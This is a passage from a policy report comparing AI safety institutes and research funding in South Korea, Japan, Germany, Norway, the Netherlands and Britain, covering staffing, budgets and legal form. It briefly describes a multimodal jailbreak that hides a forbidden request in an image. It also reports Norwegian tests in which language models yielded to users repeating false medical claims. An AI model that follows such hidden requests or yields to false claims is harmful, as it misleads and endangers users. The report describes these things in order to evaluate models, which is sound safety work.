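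The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal footing. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its work:

- analysing risks and studying safety policy;
- developing criteria and methods for evaluation;
- researching safety technology and standards;
- cooperating with other countries;
- supporting the safety duties that the Act places on developers of the largest models.

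Those developers have to identify and reduce the risks of their models and report to the minister. The institute helps with the technical side, but the minister can investigate and give orders. This role should give the Korean staff a steady supply of questions that matter to a regulator. But with only 30 people, the institute could also end up spending most of its time on compliance work.

The institute's budget is hard to separate from ETRI's, so South Korea's entry in a budget comparison is best left blank. The government's headline figure for AI is no substitute, because it mostly covers computing, industry and training. The 2026 budget proposal gave AI about 10 trillion won. If the safety institute cost 10 billion won a year, which would be generous for 30 people, that would be a thousandth of the total.

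ETRI's researchers presented some of their work at the first technical workshop between the two institutes. According to Tokyo's announcement, the workshop was on 8 and 9 October 2026.

 

Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes held their first joint technical meeting over two days, with 30 participants in total. The Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and multimodal red teaming, which uses pictures or sound as well as text. For example, an attacker might hide a forbidden request inside an image.

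This was useful to Japan, whose own red-teaming guide includes a detailed example based only on text. But the Japanese announcement gives no model names or success rates for the Korean work, so readers can't compare that work with the GLM-5.3 test to judge which institute is technically stronger. The two sides also announced no joint project.

### Borrowed officials and permanent researchers

Japan's plan for growth relies heavily on secondment, in which officials work at the institute temporarily and then return to their ministries. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for about 13 of the 30 extra staff the institute needs to reach 60. They would arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years.

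Secondment is quick because the officials already have government salaries and some knowledge of government. An open competition for specialists could easily take longer than the two to five months Japan allowed. The officials also know whom to call in their own ministries, which is valuable in an institute that answers to so many ministries.

Short postings reduce continuity. If 13 people stay for one or two years each, the institute has to replace between seven and 13 of them every year. In a staff of 60, that is an annual turnover of 11% to 22%, not counting resignations. If someone needs three months to learn the job, that takes up an eighth of a two-year posting or a quarter of a one-year posting.

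The 13 officials would not add much technical depth either. The Cabinet Office wanted five for industry guidelines, data quality and certification, three for administration, three for AI security, one for foreign relations and one to survey how people use AI. It sought mid-level officials for these posts and left the technical posts to direct hiring. This division of labour is reasonable if the 13 are not counted as researchers.

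ETRI can offer a researcher a longer career. Someone who spends five years on model testing can stay with the same employer if the institute's priorities change, and can ask colleagues in speech or computer vision for advice. The Korean institute, with 30 people, could therefore have more usable expertise than a Japanese institute of 60 with 13 short-term officials, though the published numbers aren't enough to tell. However, a laboratory can't easily replace permanent staff whose skills no longer fit, and permanent staff can still leave for industry.

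Secondment makes more sense as training for the rest of government. The Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) argued in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) that every ministry needs its own experts in AI safety and should send someone to the institute. Over five years, 13 posts would return about 30 to 65 officials to their ministries with some experience of AI safety. For example, a health ministry official who has seen a test go wrong will ask better questions about a medical chatbot.

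### Counting heads when specialists are scarce

A public target does give the institute a strong argument when a ministry is reluctant to lend someone, and it lets parliament check whether the government kept its word. Japan's target also came with money. The institute's funding from the supplementary budget rose 23-fold, from ¥380 million for the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion for 2025.

At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, or over £700,000 for each of 60 people. That is twice what the British institute's £66 million a year provides for each of 200. So money was probably not the main limit on hiring in 2026. Much of it was meant for things other than salaries, including computing, test equipment and research on robots by another national laboratory. The economy ministry's (経済産業省) *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) shows some of the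 funding passing through IPA to private contractors, who are to help produce guides, datasets and testing software.

Supplementary budgets are also a poor basis for permanent jobs, because the government decides on each one separately. The ruling party's committee therefore asked for a stable annual grant. It also wanted the institute to be allowed to pay more than civil-service rates. J-AISI says the civil-service pay limits make hiring harder. Without these two changes, a target of 200 staff mainly pushes managers to hire people who are easy to recruit.

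They can do that by borrowing more officials, adding part-time posts for professors, or counting a RIKEN scientist who goes on doing much the same work. Each raises the headcount, but moving a safety researcher from one public body to another doesn't increase the country's total. The move may still be worthwhile if it gives the researcher access to better models or to ministers, but the government should describe it as a transfer.

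A better target would count full-time equivalents and set a separate number for people who can design and run tests. If Japan kept the British proportions, an institute of 60 would need about 27 such specialists. The government could also release salary money only as the institute hires people, so that the institute doesn't rush to spend unused salaries on contracts at the end of the year. If only 15 good candidates apply, the institute would do better to hire those 15 and miss the target than to fill the other posts with people the 15 would have to supervise.

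## Germany: an institute opened before its budget was settled

Germany's AI safety institute opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026, and by late October the government still had no concrete plans for its long-term staff or funding. Germany has set no staffing targets for the institute, whereas Japan set four for its own in four months. The most detailed proposals come from outside government, and one of them would release the budget in stages as the institute recruits top researchers.

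### From Mythos to Berlin

Germany backed the Seoul statement on safety institutes in May 2024 but took two years to decide on one of its own. Fox and Leicht (2025), both members of the Kira Center think tank, argued for a German institute in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*. They warned that Britain and the United States might not share their institutes' findings in time, and that the EU's AI Office couldn't fill the gap because it has no mandate for national security. In February 2026 Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), also called for a national institute, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*.

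Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, made the specialists' request for an institute a political issue. Wählisch describes a public debate over whether attackers could use the model against the German financial system. On 8 June the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to create the institute. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted world-leading experts who could quickly test models such as Mythos. DPA's *Minister* (2026) reports that a week later the American government had blocked access to Anthropic's bug-finding models, and the interior minister warned that Germans could soon be "among the victims" of the AI race.

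The institute began as what the government calls a virtual "nucleus", made up of existing capacity at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). A spokesperson said in early August that the nucleus was already working. The institute formally opened at the end of the month, without a photo call or ceremony (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026).

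There is no public count of the people the two agencies contributed, so Germany's entry in a staff comparison has to stay blank.

### Looking for the money in the 2027 budget

In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. In its next answer, parliamentary paper 21/8727, the government said it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and would build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's notice of 27 October, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

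The cabinet had adopted its draft budget for 2027 in July, a month after the council's decision. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, went through the draft line by line. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the draft funds the institute at all, and under which heading. These are the most likely places to look:

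| Line in the draft 2027 budget | Amount | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ministry: AI governance and basic digital services | €77.8 million | −€1.6 million |
| Digital ministry: data infrastructure, data availability and AI | €81.2 million | −€7.8 million |
| Digital ministry: innovative uses of AI | €35.2 million | +€9.2 million |
| BSI: specialist running costs | €153.7 million | +€58.4 million |
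| BSI: IT equipment and software | €93.9 million | +€50.6 million |

The digital ministry's three budget lines fall by a combined €0.2 million, so they can't fund a large new institute unless the ministry cuts something else. The two BSI lines grow by €109 million, which would leave room for one, but the BSI has taken on many new tasks, and Bitkom notes that the budget does not show in detail how the extra money will be spent.

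A small institute would not show up in these figures anyway. In June 2026 a Bundestag committee estimated that two additional posts at the network agency would cost €362,000 a year, or €181,000 each, including equipment and overheads. At that rate, twenty officials would cost about €3.6 million a year, but their salaries would need no new money if they already worked for the two agencies. The draft is therefore consistent with a small institute that uses the agencies' existing staff. It contains no sign of one on the British scale in 2027, although parliament can change a draft before passing it.

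### Bitkom's proposal: €75 million, released in stages

The association Bitkom wants a much bigger institute. In its June 2026 position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, it asks for at least €100 million over the first two years, or about €50 million a year, and at least €75 million a year after that.

These figures come from a comparison with Britain, not from a costing. Bitkom puts the British institute's budget at over €76 million a year and its staff at over 250, or about €300,000 per employee for salaries, computing and everything else. At that rate, €75 million would pay for 250 people. At the network agency's €181,000 per employee, it would pay for more than 400, but with ordinary civil-service salaries and hardly any computing. The position paper doesn't divide the money between staff and computing. Fox and Leicht used the same British comparison in 2025 and arrived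 at about €60 million.

The proposal's reasoning is mostly about recruitment. Bitkom argues that the institute should first find a technical director with an international reputation, who can then assemble a strong founding team. It expects good researchers to come for the mission and the colleagues, though the institute must also pay competitively. Bitkom expects their published work to earn the respect of the frontier labs, which will let the institute test unreleased models because they benefit from its competence.

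The early steps follow the British example, but the last one doesn't, because the companies' promises of access came before the British institute's research.

Bitkom also wants the government to release the money in stages, "strictly" tied to the availability of top staff. That way, if the search for a director fails, the state has lost little money, and managers don't face the pressure to fill posts that Japan's headcount targets create.

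But good candidates will want the funding secured before they join. A researcher leaving a frontier lab needs to know that the institute will have computers and colleagues, and a promise of funds that depend on other people's decisions isn't very reassuring. Parliament could reduce the problem by approving the whole sum at the start and blocking part of it until the institute meets the conditions. German budgets already contain blocked sums, and Bitkom's review of the 2027 draft budget mentions one of €140 million for digital projects in the justice system.

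Some of the money should also come without conditions. Secure computing takes time to build, and if the government waits for the testers before ordering it, they will spend their first months unable to test anything. Out of a first-year budget of €50 million, for example, the government might release €10 million immediately for secure computing and the search for a director, and €15 million when the director starts. It could pay out the remaining €25 million as the director hires technical staff. (The split is only an illustration, since Bitkom gives no thresholds.)

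Someone also has to decide who counts as a top researcher. A minister under pressure to show progress would be tempted to set a low standard, so researchers from foreign institutes might be better judges.

Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the global technology firms. Of its members, 82% have their headquarters in Germany and 7% in the United States. Many of them sell or use AI, so it suits them that the institute Bitkom proposes would have no regulatory powers and would stay out of labour law, consumer protection and data protection. But the case for a narrow, non-regulatory institute doesn't depend on Bitkom. Fox and Leicht made it more than a year earlier, arguing that companies cooperate more readily with an adviser than with a regulator.

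### A specialist laboratory or a wider remit

Bitkom would limit the institute to four dangers of frontier models: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Researchers at DFKI want it to cover much more. Wählisch lists privacy, ethics and human oversight, along with the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement.

DFKI researchers Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski have also worked with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, on a detailed concept for an institute. Baum, who worries mainly about fragmentation, argues in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* for a "roof with interfaces" rather than simply "another centre". The institute would connect with frontier labs, industry, universities, standards bodies and public authorities.

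A coordinating body makes sense in a country with as many research centres as Germany. It could draw on experts in medicine or employment without hiring them all, and would cost less than a full laboratory. It would be slower in an emergency, though, because in the week or two before a launch it would have to find outside researchers who were free and cleared to see an unreleased model.

The DFKI researchers may also have something to gain. DFKI and CISPA both have sites in Saarbrücken, which campaigned to host the institute, and a coordinating body would presumably send work to centres like theirs.

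The budget determines how wide the remit can be. An institute with 250 staff could put 150 on frontier models and still have 100 for healthcare, employment and the rest of the remit. One with 20 borrowed officials would be spread as thinly as Australia's. At that size, Bitkom's list is the better choice, because other German authorities already deal with data protection and employment law.

The government seems instead to be widening the institute's remit. The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute is also meant to assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. They warn that an unsettled remit is a problem because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model wants to know if the institute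 might later move into regulation.

Pralle and colleagues argue that a national security institute's remit should extend beyond the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act singles out as posing a "systemic risk". Their example is a model trained on genomes, which can't chat or write software but might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

### The ban on better pay

Two rules limit what a federally funded institute in Germany can pay experienced AI researchers. If the institute is part of a federal authority, public-sector collective agreements set its salaries. An institute outside the authority is still bound by the *Besserstellungsverbot* ("ban on better treatment"), which stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The ban presumably exists so that ministries can't avoid the pay scales by setting up subsidised bodies. It does little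 harm where the state competes with other public employers for staff, but AI labs pay far more.

Bitkom, Fox and Leicht, and Pralle and colleagues all favour the same solution, a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. Pralle and colleagues explain that SPRIND's freedom comes from two sources.

SPRIND is a company under private law, so it is not bound by public-sector collective agreements as an authority is. The ban on better treatment would still apply, but section 5 of the SPRIND Act of 2023 lets the company itself decide on exceptions where there are compelling reasons. SPRIND can therefore make a candidate a binding offer without first asking a ministry.

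Section 3 of the Act also allows SPRIND to manage 30% of its annual federal funding itself, so it can carry that money into later years and move it between approved purposes. On a budget of €75 million, that would be €22.5 million. The provision would be useful with staged funding, because an institute that hired more slowly than planned could keep part of its salary money for the following year.

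A company without such a law would gain much less. Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company quickly and parliament to pass a law with the pay exemption. If the law comes later, the director and founding team, who matter most in Bitkom's plan, would have to negotiate their contracts under the old pay rule. Passing the law first would avoid this but delay the permanent institute.

A company is also not the only possible form. The British institute is part of a government department and still pays more than the usual civil-service rates. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a German public authority could get similar freedom.

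Ministers would keep plenty of control over a company because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information. Those powers preserve democratic accountability, but a minister could use them to hold back an embarrassing test result. Wählisch wants the institute to be free to publish inconvenient findings, and the company's articles of association would be a good place to guarantee that.

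### A quick start that may last too long

Germany was able to begin early because it borrowed staff. Two months after the council's decision, the nucleus was in touch with its British and French counterparts and with the EU's AI Office. This contact is useful even if the nucleus does little testing because, as Fox and Leicht had pointed out, foreign institutes will share sensitive findings only if someone in the German government can assess them. A new company with its own law would probably have needed a year or more to reach the same point.

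However, opening the institute added less capacity than it might appear. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) notes that the BSI was already doing this work before the council's decision. If the same officials now do similar work under a new name, Germany has improved coordination without adding testers.

Both agencies also enforce rules, which could discourage developers from cooperating with the institute. The network agency has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer voluntarily shows the institute a worrying result, the network agency learns of it, and the agency asks the European Commission to use its powers against the developer.

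One proposal is for the institute to share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about a particular developer. That seems hard to do while the agencies supply the staff, because an official who has seen a confidential test result still knows about it after returning to the network agency. More borrowed officials would make this worse, so the institute needs its own employees before it asks for early access to models.

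Temporary arrangements can easily become permanent, because once an institute formally exists, ministers face less pressure to fund a working one. Japan's institute, which also started inside an existing agency, still couldn't test models two years later. It has since begun testing, so an institute can recover from a weak start.

A group of agencies can also be a sensible permanent design if a government chooses it deliberately. Wählisch notes that France's institute brings together four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity. Germany has not made that choice, because it has promised a second phase, but it has not set a date, budget or location for that phase.

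The institute's long-term location is undecided, which matters more in Germany than it would in a centralised country. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries, but several other cities want it. The state of Bavaria backed Munich, and Saarland offered to cover the institute's rent for a time if it came to Saarbrücken. Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try again in the second phase. A specialist who accepts a job in Berlin now can't be sure the job will stay there.

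The government could limit the risk by setting an end date for the nucleus, perhaps December 2027, and requiring a legal form, a budget line and a permanent location by then. It can start looking for a technical director before then, since the institute will need one whatever its legal form.

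## Norway and the Netherlands: safety research funded through research councils

Unlike Germany, Norway funded AI research before model testing. It distributed more than a billion kroner for research in June 2025, then proposed a public budget for testing AI models in autumn 2026. The Netherlands has also funded university research rather than a safety institute. Both countries show how much safety research a government gets when it mainly funds good AI research in general.

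### How Norway distributed the "AI billion"

Norway's government set aside at least NOK 1 billion over five years and let the Research Council of Norway choose the projects. The council first asked for outlines and received 122, according to Råd (2024), in *Status, and the way forward for the AI research- and innovation investments*. Groups that had sent an outline could submit a full application by January 2025. Fifty did, requesting NOK 8.85 billion in total. The council funded six of the applications with NOK 1.17 billion, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)*.

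An expert panel marked each application for research quality, impact and implementation. Council staff then assessed how well the better ones fitted the call, and up to 20 groups could come for an interview. Only applications with a final mark of 6 or 7 reached the last stage, where a board chose a combination of centres rather than the top six. Together, the centres had to cover three tracks (AI's effects on society, the technology itself and innovation), and the board considered how much money the partners would add.

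The rules also required every centre to have researchers from both technology and the social sciences or humanities, at least one foreign research group, and several Norwegian partners from outside research, such as companies or public agencies. Each centre's results had to be useful to organisations beyond its partners.

The Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* describes the winners:

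| Centre | Host | Grant over five years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | University of Oslo | NOK 200 million | Accurate, interpretable and fair AI |
| SURE-AI | Simula, a state-owned research institute in Oslo | NOK 200 million | Efficient and risk-averse algorithms |
| Embodied AI | Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) | NOK 200 million | Robots |
| AI for Decisions | NTNU | NOK 200 million | Decision support in industry and infrastructure |
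| AI LEARN | University of Bergen | NOK 200 million | Education and training |
| MishMash | University of Oslo | NOK 173 million | Creative work |

Together the grants average about NOK 235 million a year. At an assumed ten kroner to the US dollar, that is just over a quarter of the British institute's annual budget, but it pays for AI research of every kind. The centres' budgets can be much larger than their grants. The University of Bergen puts AI LEARN's budget at NOK 360 million, including partners' contributions.

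### What TRUST and SURE-AI study

TRUST brings together computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers from 80 partner organisations. They plan to test their results in healthcare, transport, public administration, security and climate work, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*. The foreign-policy institute NUPI will use its share to study disinformation and the geopolitics of AI, and OsloMet has advertised a doctorate on AI in professional conduct (*PhD position within the TRUST project AI in professional conduct*). TRUST could help a welfare agency find out whether an algorithm treats claimants fairly, but it is much less likely to find out whether a new chatbot can help someone make a pathogen.

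SURE-AI is more mathematical. According to Simula's *SURE-AI*, more than 60% of its members are mathematicians, and they work on three problems: AI uses too many resources, its workings are hard to understand, and it sometimes behaves unpredictably.

The work on unpredictable behaviour comes closest to AI safety. Developers often train a model to keep its average error small. Suppose one model makes an error of size 1 in every case, while another makes no error in 99 of 100 cases and an error of size 100 in the last. Both have an average error of 1, so they score equally well on this measure, although the second might black out a city if it ran a power grid. SURE-AI aims to build risk management tools into training, which would typically mean giving rare, large errors extra weight.

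The centre's applications are in finance, renewable energy, climate and hardware, and its partners include Norway's central bank and an energy analysis firm. The same mathematics could in principle also help with language models, whose worst answers may matter more than their typical ones. Simula also promises to align AI with human values, by which it means ethics and smooth cooperation with users as well as safety.

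### Two estimates of the safety share

The narrow estimate below counts technical research on serious harms from general-purpose models. The broad estimate counts any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The council made a single grant to each centre, so the percentages are judgements based on what the centres say they study. The percentages for SURE-AI are also based on the assumption that it divides its money equally among its three problems.

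| Centre | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 10%: NOK 20 million | All: NOK 200 million |
| SURE-AI | Half of the work on risk: NOK 33 million | Risk and transparency: NOK 133 million |
| Embodied AI | None | A quarter, for safe control of robots: NOK 50 million |
| AI for Decisions | None | A quarter, for trust in decisions: NOK 50 million |
| AI LEARN and MishMash | None | None |
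| Total | NOK 53 million (5%) | NOK 433 million (37%) |

Norway therefore spends NOK 11 million a year on safety research through these centres by a narrow count, or NOK 87 million by a broad one. Simula's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) reports a turnover of NOK 300 million and 180 employees, or about NOK 1.7 million per employee. At that rate, the narrow figure would fund about six people and the broad one about 50.

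The narrow estimate is the less certain of the two. It would rise to NOK 87 million over the five years if all of SURE-AI's work on risk counted, and fall to zero if only work on the most capable models counted. Going by titles would be even less reliable. An official who counted TRUST and SURE-AI in full because their names contain "trustworthy" and "risk-averse" would report NOK 400 million, more than seven times the narrow estimate.

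Some safety research may also be going on elsewhere. The Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative* counts more than 600 active AI projects, with Norwegian or EU funding, that planned to spend NOK 1 billion in 2025. If 1% of that went to safety in the narrow sense, it would nearly equal the annual contribution of all six centres. But most additions to the portfolio don't change the safety total. For example, a maritime AI centre won a further NOK 100 million over five years. The headline of Science Business' *Research Council of Norway announces €100M* wrongly gives the amount in euros, which makes the grant look more than ten times as large.

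A government could get a better estimate by classifying individual projects instead of centres. Two people could separately record whether each project studies misuse, malfunction or loss of control, whether it concerns general-purpose models, and how many full-time equivalents work on it. They would probably disagree about some projects, and those disagreements would show how uncertain the total is. The doctorate on professional conduct would presumably count only under the broad definition. A doctorate advertised in Simula's *PhD Research Fellowship in Safety and Security Evaluation of Deployed AI Systems* could count under both if the student tests language models.

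### The safety centre that lost

Simula submitted one of the 122 outlines, for a Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security, with Professor Olav Lysne as the contact person. The Research Council of Norway's *KI-senterskisser* lists partners including the defence research institute, the National Security Authority and the telecoms company Telenor. The partners wanted to study how AI strengthens attackers, how to secure AI models and how AI could protect digital systems.

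The proposal almost certainly reached the second round. The Research Council of Norway's *50 søknader om å bli nasjonalt senter på kunstig intelligens* (2025) includes a "Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety (nAIss)", the same name with two words swapped. The council funded neither nAIss nor AI RISK, a proposed centre on the risks AI poses to society. The published results list the winners without their scores. The panel may have judged nAIss scientifically weaker, or the board may have thought that TRUST and SURE-AI already covered the subject.

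Simula still opened a safety centre, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS). Simula (2026) announced it in February 2026 and said it had been "in the works for nearly two years", so it began at about the time of the outline. Leon Moonen leads the work on security (deliberate attacks), and Michael Riegler leads the work on safety (unintended harm). Riegler says in SimulaMet's *AI Safety* that most safety work happens where models are built, while his department concentrates on systems already in use.

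The announcement gives no staff number or budget. Simula's *Research Centres* lists the digital ministry as a funder of two of the institute's other centres but lists no funder for CAISS. The Simula group's 180 employees and NOK 300 million are only upper limits for CAISS, since most of Simula works on other things. Norway's entry in a comparison of safety staff should therefore stay blank.

CAISS published its first large set of tests in August 2026, in Simula's *State of AI in Norway*. Its staff tested 21 language models with SimpleAudit, a free tool that Riegler and a colleague developed. One model plays a user who rephrases, insists and appeals to honesty over several turns, and another model scores the conversation. The scenarios involve Norwegian institutions such as the welfare agency and child protection services. The team ran each test ten times per model.

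Even the strongest open-weight model failed critically in about one in five responses under sustained pressure. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently repeated a false claim, 85–92% of responses were critical failures. The National Library built its Borealis models by adapting Google's Gemma 3 to Norwegian. On health questions, they scored up to 22.8 points higher than the originals on a 100-point scale. But the two largest Borealis models scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower than the originals on resisting false claims, perhaps because the extra training had made them more likely to go along with users.

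These scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how dangerous a model would be in a hospital, which would have other safeguards. A model also did the scoring, so its mistakes affect the results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a paper on SimpleAudit, advises against using the Norwegian scenarios for league tables and recommends that local experts review them before an organisation adopts them. Still, the work shows what a public research institute can do without early access to models. Hospitals can run the tool on their own computers, so patient data stays on site.

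### Oslo turns to frontier risks

In autumn 2026 the Norwegian government started to pay more attention to dangerous AI capabilities. It began work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety, and its prime minister launched an international appeal on AI with Finland's president (Urke 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). The 2027 budget proposal includes NOK 45 million for KI Norge, the government's AI unit, of which NOK 30 million is for safety and model evaluation (Nichele 2026, *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn*).

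That NOK 30 million is for a single year, so it is nearly three times the narrow estimate for all six research centres. At Simula's average cost, it would pay for about 18 people. Stefano Nichele, a professor and guest researcher at SimulaMet, wants them to test AI agents and groups of agents as well as models, because agents that behave acceptably alone can amplify each other's errors. Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, complains that it is easier to see what KI Norge will spend the money on than what will be better in Norway afterwards. The ministry could address this complaint by naming a few decisions the tests should inform, such as whether hospitals may use a particular model.

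On 13 November the digital ministry announced a fast-working expert group on AI and national security (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The group will consider extreme scenarios, from biological weapons to AI that escapes human control, and report by 1 March 2027. According to Jørgenrud's *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (2026), its leader is Olav Lysne, the contact person for the safety centre that the research council had turned down.

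### The Netherlands: 170 doctorates and two plans

In January 2023 the Dutch Research Council awarded €25 million over ten years to ROBUST, a programme on trustworthy AI led from the University of Amsterdam. The grant is only €2.5 million a year, but the programme's total budget is €87.3 million. The economics ministry provides €7.5 million, which leaves about €55 million for companies, universities and other partners to contribute, based on the figures in AIhub's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023).

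The money supports 170 doctoral students and 17 new laboratories, each a partnership between public researchers and private organisations. The council contributes about €147,000 of the €514,000 total per student. This is a cheap way for a research council to train people, but the partners who provide most of the money will also influence what the students work on.

ROBUST's researchers want AI systems to be precise, reproducible, resilient, transparent and secure. They work on problems in healthcare, logistics, media, food and energy. The whole programme could count as safety research under the broad definition, but probably very little of it would under the narrow one. If the share were the same as in Norway's six centres, about eight of the 170 students would work on serious harms from general-purpose models.

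The programme planned to recruit half of its students in 2023 and the other half five years later. If the partners agree, the Netherlands could use the second intake, due around 2028, to add some frontier safety projects without creating a new programme.

In a late 2025 report for the Dutch economics ministry, more than 50 experts recommended an AI Impact Institute, an agency for high-risk inventions modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, and public investment of several billion euros a year. They warned that the Netherlands risked falling behind the United States and China and becoming dependent on foreign technology, according to DutchNews.nl's *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive*. An institute based on that report would more likely help companies use AI than test models for dangerous abilities, though its name could cover either.

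The Dutch government's international AI strategy of July 2026 mentions safety and misuse. According to Holland High Tech's summary, *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026), ministers want to train diplomats in AI, form coalitions with like-minded countries and strengthen European AI capacity. The summary mentions no research grants or model testing. So of the three Dutch initiatives, only ROBUST clearly pays researchers, and its stated subjects do not include frontier risks.

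### What an open competition selects

The usual argument for open competition is that scientists know better than officials which ideas are promising. Norway's experience gives this some support. SURE-AI's mathematicians proposed applying risk management to the training of AI without an official having to suggest it. The competition also got more than 600 organisations talking to each other, and even a losing proposal may have been useful, since CAISS may have grown out of one.

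Applying takes a lot of work. NUPI's staff wrote an outline, spent an autumn in coordination meetings and negotiated their share of the budget to become a junior partner in one centre. Forty-four of the 50 full applications failed. A small country has few safety researchers, and months spent on applications seriously cut into their research time.

Critics object that calls for "trustworthy AI" mostly fund applications. They seem to be mostly right about the Dutch programme ROBUST, whose declared purpose was trustworthy AI. Each of its laboratories needs outside partners, and a hospital or a food company will naturally want help with its own systems. The Norwegian centres are a weaker test because their call was for AI research in general. Four of the six, with two-thirds of the money, work mainly on robots, industrial decisions, education or creative work, which is a reasonable result for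 such a call.

The partner rules seem to matter more than the competition itself. A team studying whether models can deceive their testers might do excellent science but have nothing to offer a bank or a municipality for years, so it would score badly on "value creation in Norwegian business", one of the Norwegian panel's criteria. Security agencies can be suitable partners, as Simula's failed proposal showed, but any country has only a few.

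Neither country has held an open competition limited to frontier safety. CIFAR's safety call in Canada shows that a research council can attract safety proposals from established professors with little money. A Norwegian or Dutch version could keep the expert panel and drop the requirement for business partners. The council would have to list the risks it cared about, because applicants could otherwise describe almost any reliability project as safety research.

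## The Alignment Project and joint testing: sharing money and work across borders

A government that doesn't want to organise its own funding competition for safety research can pay into another country's. In July 2025, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research with money from other governments, companies and charities. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country can apply. Winners usually get between £50,000 and £1 million. They may also get computing credits, advice from an experienced alignment researcher and, if their idea could become a business, private investment.

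### One round of grants, and a second that didn't open

By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so applicants from the other 34 countries received no funding.

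If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. It may have been lower, because the £27 million is best read as a ceiling. The AI minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the fund was distributing "up to £27m", according to Parallel Parliament, and the institute normally pays grant holders in arrears as they reach milestones.

Several winners came from outside AI safety. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

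The fund was large for its field when it began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of such work, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. A year later the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, promised Resolution more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

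In February, UK AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, the institute's website for *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but it may well be that several of the fund's managers had left for Resolution in June.

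### What each partner paid

The fund has 16 or so backers, but few of them have published a sum.

| Contributor | Sum announced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million (US$7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | None given |
| British public bodies: the AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | None given separately |
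| Microsoft and Anthropic | None given |
| Charities and investors: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | None given |

OpenAI supplied a fifth of the £27 million, and Canada about 2%. The Amazon credits seem to come on top of the grant money, since *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists them as an addition to the original £15 million. If so, nearly £21 million has no published breakdown, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is British public money. A researcher adding up national spending should count Canada's C$1 million under Canada and leave the rest unassigned.

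### Canada's four projects and Australia's unknown share

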